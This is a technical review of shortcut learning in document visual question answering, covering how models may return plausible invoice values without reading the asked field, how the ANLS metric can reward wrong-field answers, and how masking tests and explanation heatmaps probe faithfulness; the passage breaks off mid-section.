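# Shortcut learning in document question answering and the faithfulness of explanation maps

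## Document question answering, shortcuts and explanation maps

In document visual question answering (document VQA), a model receives an image of a document page, such as a scanned letter or invoice, and a question in ordinary language, such as "What is the total amount?" It answers with a short piece of text. Firms already use automated tools to extract names, dates and sums from invoices, and document VQA lets one model do this for any item a user can ask about.

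The running example here is an invented invoice with three lines:

| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| Subtotal | 1,200 |
| Tax | 240 |
| Total | 1,440 |

The question about this invoice is "What is the total?" and the right answer is 1,440. A label is the printed name of an item ("Total"), a value is the entry that belongs to it ("1,440"), and together they make a field. A person finds the label and reads the value next to it. A model that returns "1,440" may have done something similar, or it may have picked the largest number on the page or the one nearest the bottom. All three rules give the same answer here.

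### The data

The standard dataset is DocVQA, which Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar described in *DocVQA* (2020) and presented at a conference in 2021. They took 12,767 page images from an archive of tobacco, food, drug, fossil fuel and chemical industry documents, and remote workers wrote 50,000 questions about them. The workers had to copy each answer word for word from the page, so the correct string normally appears there. Most questions begin with "what is the" and ask for a date, title, total, amount or name. Almost all the most frequent answers are numbers.

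Mathew and colleagues tested whether very crude rules could answer the questions. Picking a random word from the page gave the exact answer to 0.58 percent of the test questions, picking the longest word 0.07 percent, and always giving the most common training answer 0.89 percent. Human volunteers reached 94.36 percent. These results rule out shortcuts that ignore the question, but Mathew and colleagues tested none that use it, such as "if the question mentions a total, return the largest amount".

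Mathew and colleagues trained some of their baseline models to find the answer's position in the page's text, and approximated that position as the first place where the answer string occurs. If an invoice prints 1,440 under "Amount due" near the top and again under "Total" at the bottom, such a model learns to point to the "Amount due" field when the question is about the total.

A larger dataset, PFL-DocVQA, consists entirely of invoices. *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* (Tito, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to study what models leak about the companies in their training data. It has 336,842 question-answer pairs on 117,661 pages from 6,574 invoice providers. Each question is about a key, such as the tax number, and the answer is its value, so every question is about a field. However, invoices from the same provider usually share a layout and a logo, and a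 model trained on enough of them could learn where the total appears without learning to find the word "total".

There is some evidence that familiarity with a provider helps. After training on these invoices, the VT5 model gave the exact answer to 85.92 percent of questions about providers in its training data and 76.53 percent of questions about new ones. Before that training, the two figures were almost equal (37.62 and 37.84 percent), so the new providers' invoices were not inherently harder. Tito and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to memorisation. We can't tell from the gap alone whether the model had memorised facts about the providers or the look of their invoices.

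### From page to answer

VT5 is based on optical character recognition (OCR). OCR software first transcribes the text on the page and records the position of each word. The model then generates an answer from the question, the transcribed words with their coordinates, and visual features from the page image. Any transcription errors become part of the model's input.

OCR-free models work from the pixels. In Donut, which Kim, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *OCR-free Document Understanding Transformer*, introduced, an image encoder cuts the page into small patches and turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what is in each part of the page and its surroundings. A text decoder takes these vectors, starts from the question as a prompt, and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a page image *x*, a question *q* and an answer made of *m* tokens,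 the probability of the answer is

$$p(y \mid x, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, q).$$

Training on questions and answers raises this probability for the correct string. The objective has no term for where on the page the string should come from or for the label, so it rewards a model that produces "1,440" for a bad reason as much as one that produces it for a good reason.

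*Pix2Struct* (Lee, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) has the same encoder-decoder design but, unusually, draws the question as a header on top of the page image, so that the model receives both as one picture. Before it saw any document questions, the model trained on 80 million screenshots of web pages. Lee and colleagues hid half of the text in a chosen part of each screenshot, and the model had to write out the whole part in simplified HTML, including the hidden words. This gave the model good practice in using layout, but also in supplying text it couldn't see, which may be why it still gives a value when an experimenter has covered it up.

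General vision-language models now do document VQA among other tasks. A common design attaches an image encoder to a large language model and trains them together to follow instructions about pictures. *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification* (2026) sorts current document models by whether they contain a large language model and whether they depend on OCR. Research on explanations has mostly used smaller models. *DocVXQA* (Souibgui, Choi and colleagues, 2025) builds its explainable system on Pix2Struct, and *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) uses both Pix2Struct and Donut. One practical reason is that many explanation methods need access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the strongest general models often don't provide. The evidence on how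 explanation maps behave therefore comes largely from models that are no longer the best at answering questions.

### How the answer is scored

Exact matching is harsh on a model that finds the right text and misreads one character. The usual remedy is average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, proposed for questions about text in photographs. The Levenshtein distance *d* between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length *L* of the longer string, as in the formula in *EKTVQA* (2021), a paper on the same kind of question, gives a number between 0 and 1. The score for one answer is then

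$$s = \begin{cases} 1 - d/L & \text{if } d/L < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } d/L \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

If a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts. ANLS is the mean of *s* over all questions.

Suppose the correct answer on some page is "$180,000" and the model returns "$180,00". One character is missing out of eight, so the score is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Accounting software that strips the comma would book 18,000, a tenth of the real sum. The invoice gives three more cases:

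| Returned | Correct | Edits | Longer string | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,240 | 1,440 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 1,200 (the subtotal) | 1,440 | 2 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 240 (the tax) | 1,440 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The amount 1,240 is wrong and appears nowhere on the page, yet it earns four fifths of a point. The subtotal is perhaps the more telling case. Biten and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 because an answer that is half wrong is probably the wrong piece of text, while a closer one is probably a reading error. That is sensible for names and words, but amounts on an invoice are short and share many characters, so a correctly read value from the wrong field can pass as a slight misreading of the right one. ANLS therefore gives credit to plausible wrong values, most readily where fields look alike.

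The effect on reported results may not be small. Indrehus and colleagues list Pix2Struct on PFL-DocVQA with an exact-match accuracy of 0.80 and an ANLS of 0.92. If each exact match earns a full point, the remaining fifth of the answers must average (0.92 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.6, which is also the score for answering with the subtotal. Many of these answers may contain only harmless slips in a long name or address, but the two averages don't show how many were instead taken from a neighbouring field.

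### Shortcuts and field grounding

Even a perfect exact-match score would not show how the model chose its answers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Later work relies on this definition. They also brought together problems that researchers had studied under other names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

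Their toy example is a network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training data. They also fit any test set drawn from the same distribution, so a high score on such a test doesn't show which rule the network learned. Only data that differ systematically from the training set, called out-of-distribution data, can show this.

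On invoices, returning the largest amount is a shortcut comparable to relying on location. The total is normally the largest figure because it is the sum of the other lines. If ordinary invoices are split at random, this pattern holds in both the training and test pages. The shortcut fails on an invoice that also prints a credit limit of 5,000 when the total is smaller.

Geirhos and colleagues grant that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". This is a difficulty for documents because position is a good clue. It would be odd to call every use of layout a shortcut, since people also expect the total near the bottom and use alignment to match numbers with words.

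Field grounding is a more precise requirement, which a model's answer meets if it depends on the link between the asked field's label and its value, and not only on the value being visible. The model may use position to establish that link. But if someone swapped the words "Tax" and "Total" on the invoice and left the numbers in place, the answer to "What is the total?" should become 240. A model that still answers 1,440 has found a plausible amount without using that link.

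Correct answers without grounding are common in at least one neighbouring field, question answering about photographs. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) sorted models' answers by correctness and by whether the model had relied on the relevant objects. On one benchmark, an older model, UpDn, answered 64.5 percent of the ordinary test questions correctly, but 45.9 of those points came from answers with bad grounding. On test data with a deliberately shifted distribution, it answered 44.6 percent correctly, and 29.7 of those points came from answers with bad grounding. These rates don't carry over to invoices or to current models, but they show that an accuracy figure can hide many ungrounded answers, even on a test designed to expose them.

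### What a heatmap adds

An explanation map scores each region of the page and is meant to show which regions the model's answer depends on. It usually appears as a heatmap over the page, or as a mask that leaves only the high-scoring regions visible. The scores can come from the model's attention weights, from gradients, from hiding parts of the page and recording the effect, or from a component trained to produce them.

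Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of such a map. It is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Neither property guarantees the other. They argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people can only say whether a map matches their own idea of the right evidence. If they already knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the map. The same objection applies to scoring a map by its overlap with a box that an annotator drew around the answer.

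An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They also doubt that any explanation method will be faithful in every case, and prefer to ask how faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs. One can treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input matter, and test that claim by changing the input.

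A heatmap of the invoice that is bright over 1,440 and dark elsewhere is plausible. It may even be faithful in what it shows, since the model presumably needed those digits to write them down. But it can't distinguish a model that matches labels from one that picks the largest amount, because both need those digits. Souibgui and colleagues found a related weakness in the raw attention maps of a document model, which tend to highlight every occurrence of the answer without indicating why the model selected it. The framework of Reich and Schultz also covers this case. They treat reasoning and grounding as separate requirements, but a correct answer that comes from the right region through faulty reasoning falls in the same measured category as one that is right in every respect.

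A map that is bright over both "Total" and "1,440" cannot show that the model chose the value because of the label, though it looks more reassuring. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that heatmap explanations assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. Field grounding depends on how two parts combine, but a map only gives each part its own score. A model that picks the largest amount and also responds to any bold word near the bottom of the page could produce the same map.

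## How a model finds a plausible value without reading the asked field

A model can get an invoice total right without the word "Total" by relying on the size or position of the amount, the issuer's usual layout or the wording of the question. It can also repeat an answer it memorised in training.

### Two models with the same output

Imagine two very simple models. Each finds all the amounts on a page, gives amount *i* a score *s*ᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

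$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The label reader gives a score of 4 to the amount whose label matches the question. The largest-amount model ignores the labels and gives a score of 4 to the largest amount. Both give every other amount a score of 0.

If the question is "What is the total?", both models give 1,440 a score of 4 on the example invoice, and 1,200 and 240 a score of 0. The probability of the right answer is therefore the same for both:

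$$p(1{,}440) = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + 2} \approx 0.96$$

The two models even agree on the wrong answers, assigning just under 0.02 to each. On any invoice whose total is its largest amount, they have the same accuracy, ANLS, confidence and training loss, so testing on more invoices of this kind wouldn't help to tell them apart.

An invoice that prints a credit limit of 5,000 as well as the total of 1,440 would distinguish a model that reads the label from one that picks the largest amount. The label reader still gives the total a probability of about 0.95, while the largest-amount model gives about 0.95 to the credit limit and less than 0.02 to the total.

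Rules almost as crude can do well on real benchmarks. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) tests language models on court documents and compares them with a simple text scan. The scan searches the first 1,500 characters of a document for the names of the possible answers and returns the longest one it finds, or the most common answer if it finds none. On one Dutch task the scan was right 96 percent of the time, while always giving the most common answer would score 50 percent. On a Polish task the scan scored 66 percent, compared with 33 percent for the most common answer, and seven language models beat the scan by only 1 to 7 points. Their scores on the Polish task are little evidence that they did much more than the scan, though they don't prove that the models used the same method.

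### Why training keeps a shortcut

Training lowers the loss, which for a single answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct string. Guessing equally among the three amounts on the invoice gives a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The largest-amount model has a loss of only 0.036 there, so learning what the labels mean would reduce its loss very little.

We can see the effect on learning by putting both cues into one model. Let the score of an amount be *a* if it is the largest on the page, plus *b* if its label matches the question. On the example invoice the total gets *a* + *b* and the other amounts get 0. If *p* is the probability of the total and *L* the loss, then

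$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -(1 - p).$$

At the start, with *a* = *b* = 0, *p* is 1/3 and the size of the gradient is 0.67. Once *a* has reached 4, the gradient has shrunk to 0.035, about a nineteenth of its initial size. The gradient for *b* is also this small, even if *b* is still 0 and the model can't match a single label.

The formula gives *a* and *b* equal gradients, so if *a* grows first, it is probably because size and position are easier for a network to pick up than labels. To match a label, the network has to read the question, find the corresponding words on the page (which may be "Amount due"), and work out which number belongs to them. Suppose *a* learns ten times as fast as *b*. Since they always have the same gradient, *a* stays ten times as large, and when their sum reaches 4, *a* is about 3.6 and *b* about 0.4. The model has learned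 to read labels a little, but on the invoice with the credit limit it would still answer 5,000 with a probability of 0.92.

Exceptions in the training data can correct this. When the credit-limit invoice appears in training, the largest-amount model gives the right answer a probability below 0.02, and the gradient on *b* is 0.98. One such invoice strengthens label reading as much as 28 ordinary ones, so if about one invoice in 29 were an exception, the exceptions would supply half of the total gradient on *b*.

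This account is simplified, since real networks don't keep their cues in two separate numbers and common training algorithms rescale small gradients. It explains how a shortcut can survive training that looks successful, but whether one does depends on the data and the model.

### Answer type and position

The simplest cue is the type of answer. The model uses the question only to determine whether to return an amount, a date or a name, then returns some string of that type from the page. This works on a letter with a single date. It fails when several strings have the right type, as on almost every invoice, unless the model has another cue to choose between them.

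A model can also produce a string of the right type that isn't on the page. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, tested language models on text that OCR software had extracted from receipts and forms. On one receipt, the software misread the date 7/6/2016 as "7/0z018", and Qwen2.5-7B returned 7/02/2018. This is a valid date, so someone who saw only the output would have no reason to doubt it.

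A model that relies on position uses coordinates or visual features to return whatever text is in the usual place, such as the bottom right corner of the page or just after a certain other piece of text. This shortcut fails when the layout changes. If a supplier adds the line "Deposit paid 500" below the total, a model that reads the last amount on the page will return 500 instead of the total.

Another case from Anvari involves relative position. On a restaurant receipt, the OCR software had moved the prices by one line, so that an item costing 28.000 stood next to 7.000, the price of the item below it. The last item stood next to 88.000, the receipt's total. Qwen2.5-7B returned wrong values for three items. These errors were not due to the model alone, since the text it received no longer showed which price belonged to which item. Every wrong value was a real price from the right receipt,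 which makes such errors difficult to notice.

Anvari also measured how often a model returned a field's name and how often it returned both the name and the exact value. The best model on scanned forms, working from clean text and without examples in the prompt, returned 63.3 percent of the field names but only 50.4 percent of the complete pairs. The gap was wider on receipts, where the same model scored 99.5 and 68.7 percent, but the receipt prompt listed the four field names, so the model could copy them without finding anything. Many of its wrong values were close to correct, since it scored 0.89 when partly matching values received credit. The models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters and saw text without the page image. The experiment shows that the right field name in the output is poor evidence that the value belongs to it, although it was not designed to test for shortcuts.

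### Question wording

A model can sometimes answer correctly from the wording of the question alone. In *DSGym* (2026), a study of AI agents for data science, an agent had to say whether a variable called "smoke" was numerical or categorical. It didn't have the data file, but it correctly answered "categorical" because such variables usually are. The same guess would be wrong if the file recorded cigarettes per day.

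A model can use a question's wording to choose a rule for searching the page, such as "largest amount" for questions with the word "total" and "smallest amount" for questions with the word "tax". It still needs the page, because the wording alone can't supply the total of a new invoice. Document datasets include questions about many fields, so a model that always returned the largest amount would soon fail, but one with a rule for each common question word could do well on all of them. It would fail on a question like "What is the total tax?", where the rule for "total" gives 1,440 and the right answer is 240.

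The best evidence for rules that combine the question with the image comes from an older study of photographs. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for such rules in VQA v2, a large dataset of questions about photos. They reduced each training example to the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the photo, and the answer. An algorithm then searched for words and objects that often occurred together with one particular answer. For example, if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photo contains a racket, the answer is usually "tennis". This rule applied to 667 training examples and was right for 98 percent of them. It was just as accurate on the validation set, but it fails when someone asks about the sport being played on a field in the background.

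The search found about 1.12 million rules, and about 90 percent of them combined words with objects. Dancette and colleagues built a classifier from the most reliable rules. It answered 42 percent of the validation questions correctly, although it had no information about word order or object positions.

Every applicable rule gave a wrong answer on 63,298 of the validation examples. A model called UpDown scored 63.5 percent on the whole validation set and 33.9 percent on these examples. ViLBERT, which was pretrained on other data, fell from 67.8 to 39.2 percent. We would expect such a drop if the models used similar rules, but the examples may also be harder for other reasons. For instance, fewer of them have the answer "yes" or "no".

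The results for single rules are more direct. One rule gives the answer "skateboarding" if the question contains "sport", "this" and "what" and the photo contains a skateboard. Both models gave this answer on all 31 validation examples to which the rule applied, including the four where it was wrong. Dancette and colleagues chose this rule from those with the highest agreement, so it isn't typical, but the models' errors on those four examples are hard to explain as general difficulty. They also tried seven methods for reducing bias in UpDown. None raised its accuracy on the difficult examples by more than half a point, and three lowered it.

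These rules always give a fixed answer, such as "tennis". A rule for invoices would have to give a way of choosing a value, because every invoice has its own total. Document models plausibly learn such rules in the same way, but the photo results don't establish this.

Testing a model on a second dataset may not reveal that it relies on shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied models that answer questions from a text passage. For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing words near the question's words in the passage, they split the validation set by whether the shortcut gave the right answer. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut by the relative drop in accuracy between the two parts. They then ranked the models by this measure and compared the ranking with the models' accuracy on other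 datasets.

Some of these datasets were nearly useless as a check. Ranking by accuracy on ordinary validation data correlated fairly well with the shortcut ranking, at 0.70 on a scale where 1 means the same order. For accuracy on NaturalQuestions, a dataset from a different source, the correlation was 0.09. Štefánik and colleagues found a partial explanation, which is that the shortcuts also worked in the other datasets. When they trained new models on those datasets, most relied on the shortcuts at least as much as a model trained on the original data, and two relied on them about five times as much.

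A test set of invoices from another country, with new layouts and another language, may still not expose a model that picks the largest amount as the total, because the total is normally the largest amount there too. To expose the shortcut, test data have to differ in the regularity it depends on.

### The issuer's template

A model that recognises the issuer from the logo, the layout or some recurring text can return whatever text appears where this issuer usually prints the total. For a field that never changes, such as the issuer's own name, it can return a memorised string. This fails with a new issuer, or when a known one redesigns its invoices.

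Public benchmarks have given models many opportunities to do this. Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks*, examined two of the datasets that Anvari later used. In SROIE, models extract the company, address, date and total from scanned receipts. Receipts from the same business look alike, and 75 percent of the official test set shared a template with the training set. One group contained 76 matching receipts. In FUNSD, a set of scanned forms, they counted two forms as the same template if their printed labels overlapped by at least 70 percent. By this standard, 8 of the 50 test forms shared a template with a training form.

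They then re-split both datasets so that no template appeared on both sides of the split, and retrained a range of models. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of extracted items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the model extracts).

| | Receipts (SROIE) | Forms (FUNSD) |
|---|---|---|
| Test documents with a template from the training set | 75% | 16% |
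| Average drop in F1 after the new split, text-only models | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Average drop in F1 after the new split, models that also use layout or images | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The drop was larger where the overlap had been larger, as we would expect if templates were the cause. On receipts, the average over all models fell from 94.3 to 85.6. However, the new test sets contain different documents, which may simply be harder.

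Text-only models lost the most, which is a little surprising because they can't see the layout. They may have relied on recurring text instead. Two of the four fields on a receipt, the company and its address, are the same on every receipt from that company, so a model can learn to recognise those strings. The precision of the smaller version of BERT, a text-only model, fell from 92.4 to 77.0 percent, while its recall fell only from 92.7 to 86.2 percent. On unfamiliar receipts, it still found most of the right text but also marked a lot of wrong text. Laatiri and colleagues pooled all four fields in these scores, so we don't know how much of the drop came from the totals.

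VT5's 9.4-point advantage on invoices from known providers is consistent with this explanation. To find out what the model had memorised, Tito and colleagues asked it for the provider's name after blurring the name in the image and deleting it from the OCR text. VT5 still gave the exact name for 3.55 percent of documents from known providers, compared with 0.17 percent from unknown ones. The correct answers for unknown providers probably came from leftover clues, such as a web address that contained the name. Before it was trained on these invoices, the model never gave the exact name. For email addresses, the rate was 13 percent with known providers and zero with unknown ones, but the unknown group had only eight documents.

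None of the test invoices were in the training data, so VT5 must have connected a name with something else on the page, such as the logo or the wording. However, full recall was rare and probably explains only a small part of the 9.4 points. Learning where a provider prints information may explain more, and a partly memorised name could also help the model read a visible one.

VT5 sometimes produced wrong answers from memory too. Tito and colleagues asked it for tax numbers on pages that came from unknown providers and didn't contain one. It returned the same number 280 times, and that number belonged to a company in the training data.

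Differential privacy reduced the problem. This training method limits how much any one provider's documents can affect the model by clipping each provider's contribution and adding random noise. The rate for hidden names fell to 0.03 percent, and the gap between known and unknown providers fell from 9.4 to 2.6 points. But overall accuracy dropped from 82 to 60 percent, even at the weakest privacy setting tested.

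### Recalling one training answer

A model may also memorise the answer to a single training question. The question and parts of the page then prompt the model to output a string stored in its weights. This answer is right if the page was in the training data, but if the page only resembles a training page, the model may return the value from the training page, such as last month's total when asked about this month's invoice.

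In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can answer correctly when the answer is not visible on the page. They trained Donut, two sizes of Pix2Struct, and the 5-billion-parameter general vision-language model PaLI-3 on DocVQA. They then covered every occurrence of the answer on a training page with a white box and asked the training question again. If the model still gave the right answer, they called that answer extractable.

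A model can answer such a question correctly without having memorized the answer, because the OCR software may have missed one occurrence or the model may be able to infer the answer from the rest of the page. On the example invoice, a model could add 1,200 and 240 to get 1,440. Pinto and colleagues therefore inspected about 5,400 randomly chosen answers by hand. They discarded those that were still visible or easy to infer, including totals of visible lists, which left 4,654.

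To separate memory from good guessing, they trained a second copy of each model without these 4,654 examples, so it could answer them only by generalising from other pages or by luck. The memorised answers are those that the normal model gives but the second copy does not. For Donut and Pix2Struct, the second copy's answers were mostly page numbers, table numbers and the names of organisations that appear often in the dataset. PaLI-3 could also draw on some chemistry and geography from its earlier training.

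Training involves chance, so two copies of a model could differ on an answer for no interesting reason. As a check, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 copies each of Donut and the smaller Pix2Struct on different random selections of the data, so that each example was in the training set for 25 copies and absent for the other 25. They scored an example by the difference between two probabilities, both for pages with the answer covered:

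$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{example in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{example not in training})$$

A score of 1 means that a model gives the hidden answer only if it has trained on that example. Most of the answers that the simpler method identified as memorised had positive scores, and models that hadn't trained on the example almost never gave them. The scores varied a lot between 0 and 1, so training runs don't all memorise the same answers.

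At its highest image resolution, Donut had memorised 63 of the 4,654 answers, or 1.4 percent. Pix2Struct had memorised about 94. PaLI-3 relied mostly on generalisation for the questions it could answer at high resolution. The memorised answers were a small share, but they included people's names and ticket serial numbers, some of which occurred only once in about 40,000 training examples.

When Pinto and colleagues trained Donut on images of lower and lower resolution, the number of memorised answers rose from 63 to 109, 168 and finally 756, which is 16 percent. They attribute this to text being harder to read in small images, which makes memorising an easier way to reduce the loss. As in the training argument above, the model learns to read less when reading is difficult and something else predicts the answer.

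They also changed the question and the page to see what triggered the memory:

| What the model received | Donut | Pix2Struct |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, original page with the answer covered | 63 | about 94 |
| Original question, original page with all text removed | 26 | 27 |
| Original question, unrelated page | 4 | 21 |
| Unrelated question, original page with the answer covered | 0 | 0 |

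Both models could recall some answers from the question and the bare layout, although the surrounding text clearly helped. A few answers needed only the question. Neither model recalled an answer from the page without its question, and rewording the question reduced recall more than rotating or shifting the page did. Memorised answers may therefore be hard to detect from a heatmap of the page, because part of the cause may be in the question.

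Pinto and colleagues' most successful countermeasure was to add a copy of each training example with the answer covered and "ANSWER NOT PRESENT" as the correct response. This left 2 memorised answers in Donut and none in the other models. It also raised ANLS on held-out questions by 1.2 to 3.4 points. Rewording users' questions or adding random characters to them left Donut with 26 to 38 memorised answers and lowered ANLS by at least 3 points.

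This training also somewhat discourages the largest-amount rule. With 1,440 covered, the rule would return 1,200, which is wrong according to the training label. But the added pages always have a gap where the answer was, and pages that still contain the answer never do. The model could learn to respond to the gap and otherwise keep choosing the largest amount. Adding pages with some other value covered and the answer left visible would make this shortcut less useful.

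Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiment on document models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is *Watch Out Your Album!* (2025), which found that multimodal language models can memorise private information during training even when it is irrelevant to their task. The private information was synthetic, and the study did not repeat the test with covered answers. Of the models that Pinto and colleagues tested, PaLI-3 had the most extensive pretraining and memorised the least, so newer models may memorise even less. But DocVQA has been public since 2020, so a newer model may have seen its questions and answers before anyone tests it on them.

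## Removing the evidence from the page

The removal test involves hiding part of a page and asking the question again to find out whether the answer depends on that part. Pinto and colleagues used it to look for memorised answers. The test is easy to run, but people often conclude more from the result than it can support.

### The test step by step

A careful removal test on a document model has six steps:

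1. Ask the question about the intact page, and keep the items that the model answers correctly.
2. Locate the value that answers the question.
3. Cover the value with a plain box and ask again.
4. Uncover it, cover a random area of the same size elsewhere, and ask again.
5. Ask the question without any document.
6. Compare the answers.

The random mask serves as a control, because any box on a page may disturb a model. In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) used photographs and hid the small object that a question was about. This reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model, by 22.1 percentage points more than hiding an equal area elsewhere. The extra drop is therefore due to what the box covered.

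Asking a model a question without the document shows what it can answer from the question alone. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that all the vision-language models it tested fell to nearly chance accuracy without an image. Some models return nothing when they have no image, and *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) describes one, Molmo-7B-D, which needed a uniform grey picture instead. Removing the document doesn't reveal all memorised answers, since Pinto and colleagues found many that a model could recall only when it saw the rest of the page.

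The comparison in the last step can be yes/no (did the answer change?) or graded. The graded version measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. If *y* is that answer, *x* the page, *q* the question and *x*∖*R* the page with region *R* hidden, the fall is

$$\Delta(R) = \log p(y \mid x, q) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus R}, q).$$

If the probability of 1,440 drops from 0.96 to 0.55, the model still answers 1,440, so the yes/no test shows no change, but Δ is 0.56. If it drops to 0.01, Δ is about 4.6. The graded version requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

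*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this measure to language models that answer from a text, deleting sentences to hide them. *VC-OPD* (Feng, 2026) calculates it for each word of a reply by comparing the original image with a corrupted one, so that training can focus on the words that depend on the image. Feng calls the result a proxy for visual dependence, not a rigorous causal estimate, because it depends on what the corruption removes and leaves intact. One can also subtract the effect of a random mask from that of the real one, as *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) does for medical images.

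### The test on the invoice

For the two invented models, the test on the example invoice gives these results:

| Hidden value | Label reader | Largest-amount model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440 (0.96) | 1,440 (0.96) |
| 240, as a control | 1,440 (0.98) | 1,440 (0.98) |
| 1,440 | 1,200 or 240 (0.50 each) | 1,200 (0.98) |

When 1,440 is hidden, neither remaining amount has a label that matches the question. The label reader scores both 0, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. The largest-amount model gives the larger of the two a probability of *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + 1), or about 0.98.

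Both answers change, and neither changes under the control mask, so the yes/no test gives the same result for both models. The graded test can't distinguish them either, because neither model can output an amount that is hidden, and the probability of 1,440 falls to zero in both. The test can rule out that a model produced 1,440 from memory or by addition, but it can't show that the word "Total" affected the answer.

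The wrong answers differ, and a researcher who recorded them over many invoices would notice that one model always falls back on the next largest amount. This is only a hint, because a model that chooses by label might also give that answer. It might give "Subtotal" a score of 2 because the word contains "total", and would then answer 1,200 with a probability of 0.88.

The first step of the test, which drops wrong answers, also makes the shortcut harder to find. The largest-amount model gets the invoice with the credit limit of 5,000 wrong, so that item is dropped, leaving only invoices on which the shortcut and the intended rule agree. Running the test on wrong answers too would help. If someone hides the 5,000, the largest-amount model switches to 1,440, which shows that the credit limit affected its answer to a question about the total.

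### The region, the fact and the source

Long documents often state the same fact in several places. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, call the places that a dataset's annotators did not mark as evidence copies. They distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse:

- **Is this region necessary?** Hide the region and see whether the answer changes.
- **Does the answer depend on the fact?** Hide every place that states the fact and see whether the answer changes.
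- **Which place did the model read?** Masking can't settle this if more than one place states the fact.

Suppose the example invoice also prints "Amount due 1,440" near the top, and the label reader accepts "Amount due" as a match for "total". Both models give each place a score of 4, so the probability of answering 1,440 is 2*e*⁴/(2*e*⁴ + 2), or 0.98. If we hide either place, the probability is still 0.96, and its logarithm falls by only 0.018. Each region is unnecessary on its own, but if we hide both, neither model can answer 1,440, so the answer depends entirely on the fact. Someone who hid only the value next to "Total" might wrongly conclude that the models weren't using the document.

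Masking can't identify which of the two places a model read. Suppose one model reads the page from the top and stops at the first suitable amount, and another does the same from the bottom. Both answer 1,440 when the page is intact or when one place is hidden, and neither answers correctly when both are hidden. Changing one of the amounts to 1,540 would distinguish the models, but it would only show which place each one uses when the amounts differ. A real model might not behave the same way when they agree.

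Dependence on the fact is also weaker than field grounding, since the largest-amount model has the first without the second.

### How often documents repeat a fact

Yuan and colleagues checked 220 questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark about long PDFs, and 200 from MMDocRAG, where a model answers from a list of retrieved passages and images. They counted only strict copies, which state the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" is not a strict copy of 33 percent.

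In the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 19.5 percent of the 154 usable questions had a strict copy outside the marked evidence. In MMDocRAG, 28 percent had an unmarked passage or image that supplied a required fact by itself. Many copies are in a different form from the original, such as a sentence that restates a number from a chart. Financial reports had the most, with copies for 14 of 26 questions in the combined samples, partly because several statements in a report may give the same figure.

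These rates are probably too low. Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and two people independently rechecked 60 of the questions. They confirmed most of the copies Claude had found, but in each benchmark both also found copies in 2 of the 15 questions it had marked as having none. Correcting for these misses would raise the MMLongBench-Doc rate to between 30 and 33 percent, though the correction is rough because it is based on only 15 questions. The rate was 43 percent in an earlier sample that Yuan and colleagues used to develop their method, and they can't fully explain the difference.

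Nobody seems to have made a similar count for invoices. A one-page invoice has less room for repetition than an annual report, but many invoices show the amount due both below the line items and in a summary box or on a payment slip.

### What a single mask misses

To measure how copies affect the removal test, Yuan and colleagues selected 59 facts with copies and 98 controls, which are facts whose key words or numbers occurred only in the marked evidence. The main test excluded three facts whose copy was on the same page as the evidence, leaving 56 with copies. Each model received six pages, including the page with the evidence, the page with the copy if there was one, and distractors. Grey boxes covered either the marked evidence, every known place that stated the fact, or random lines with the same total area.

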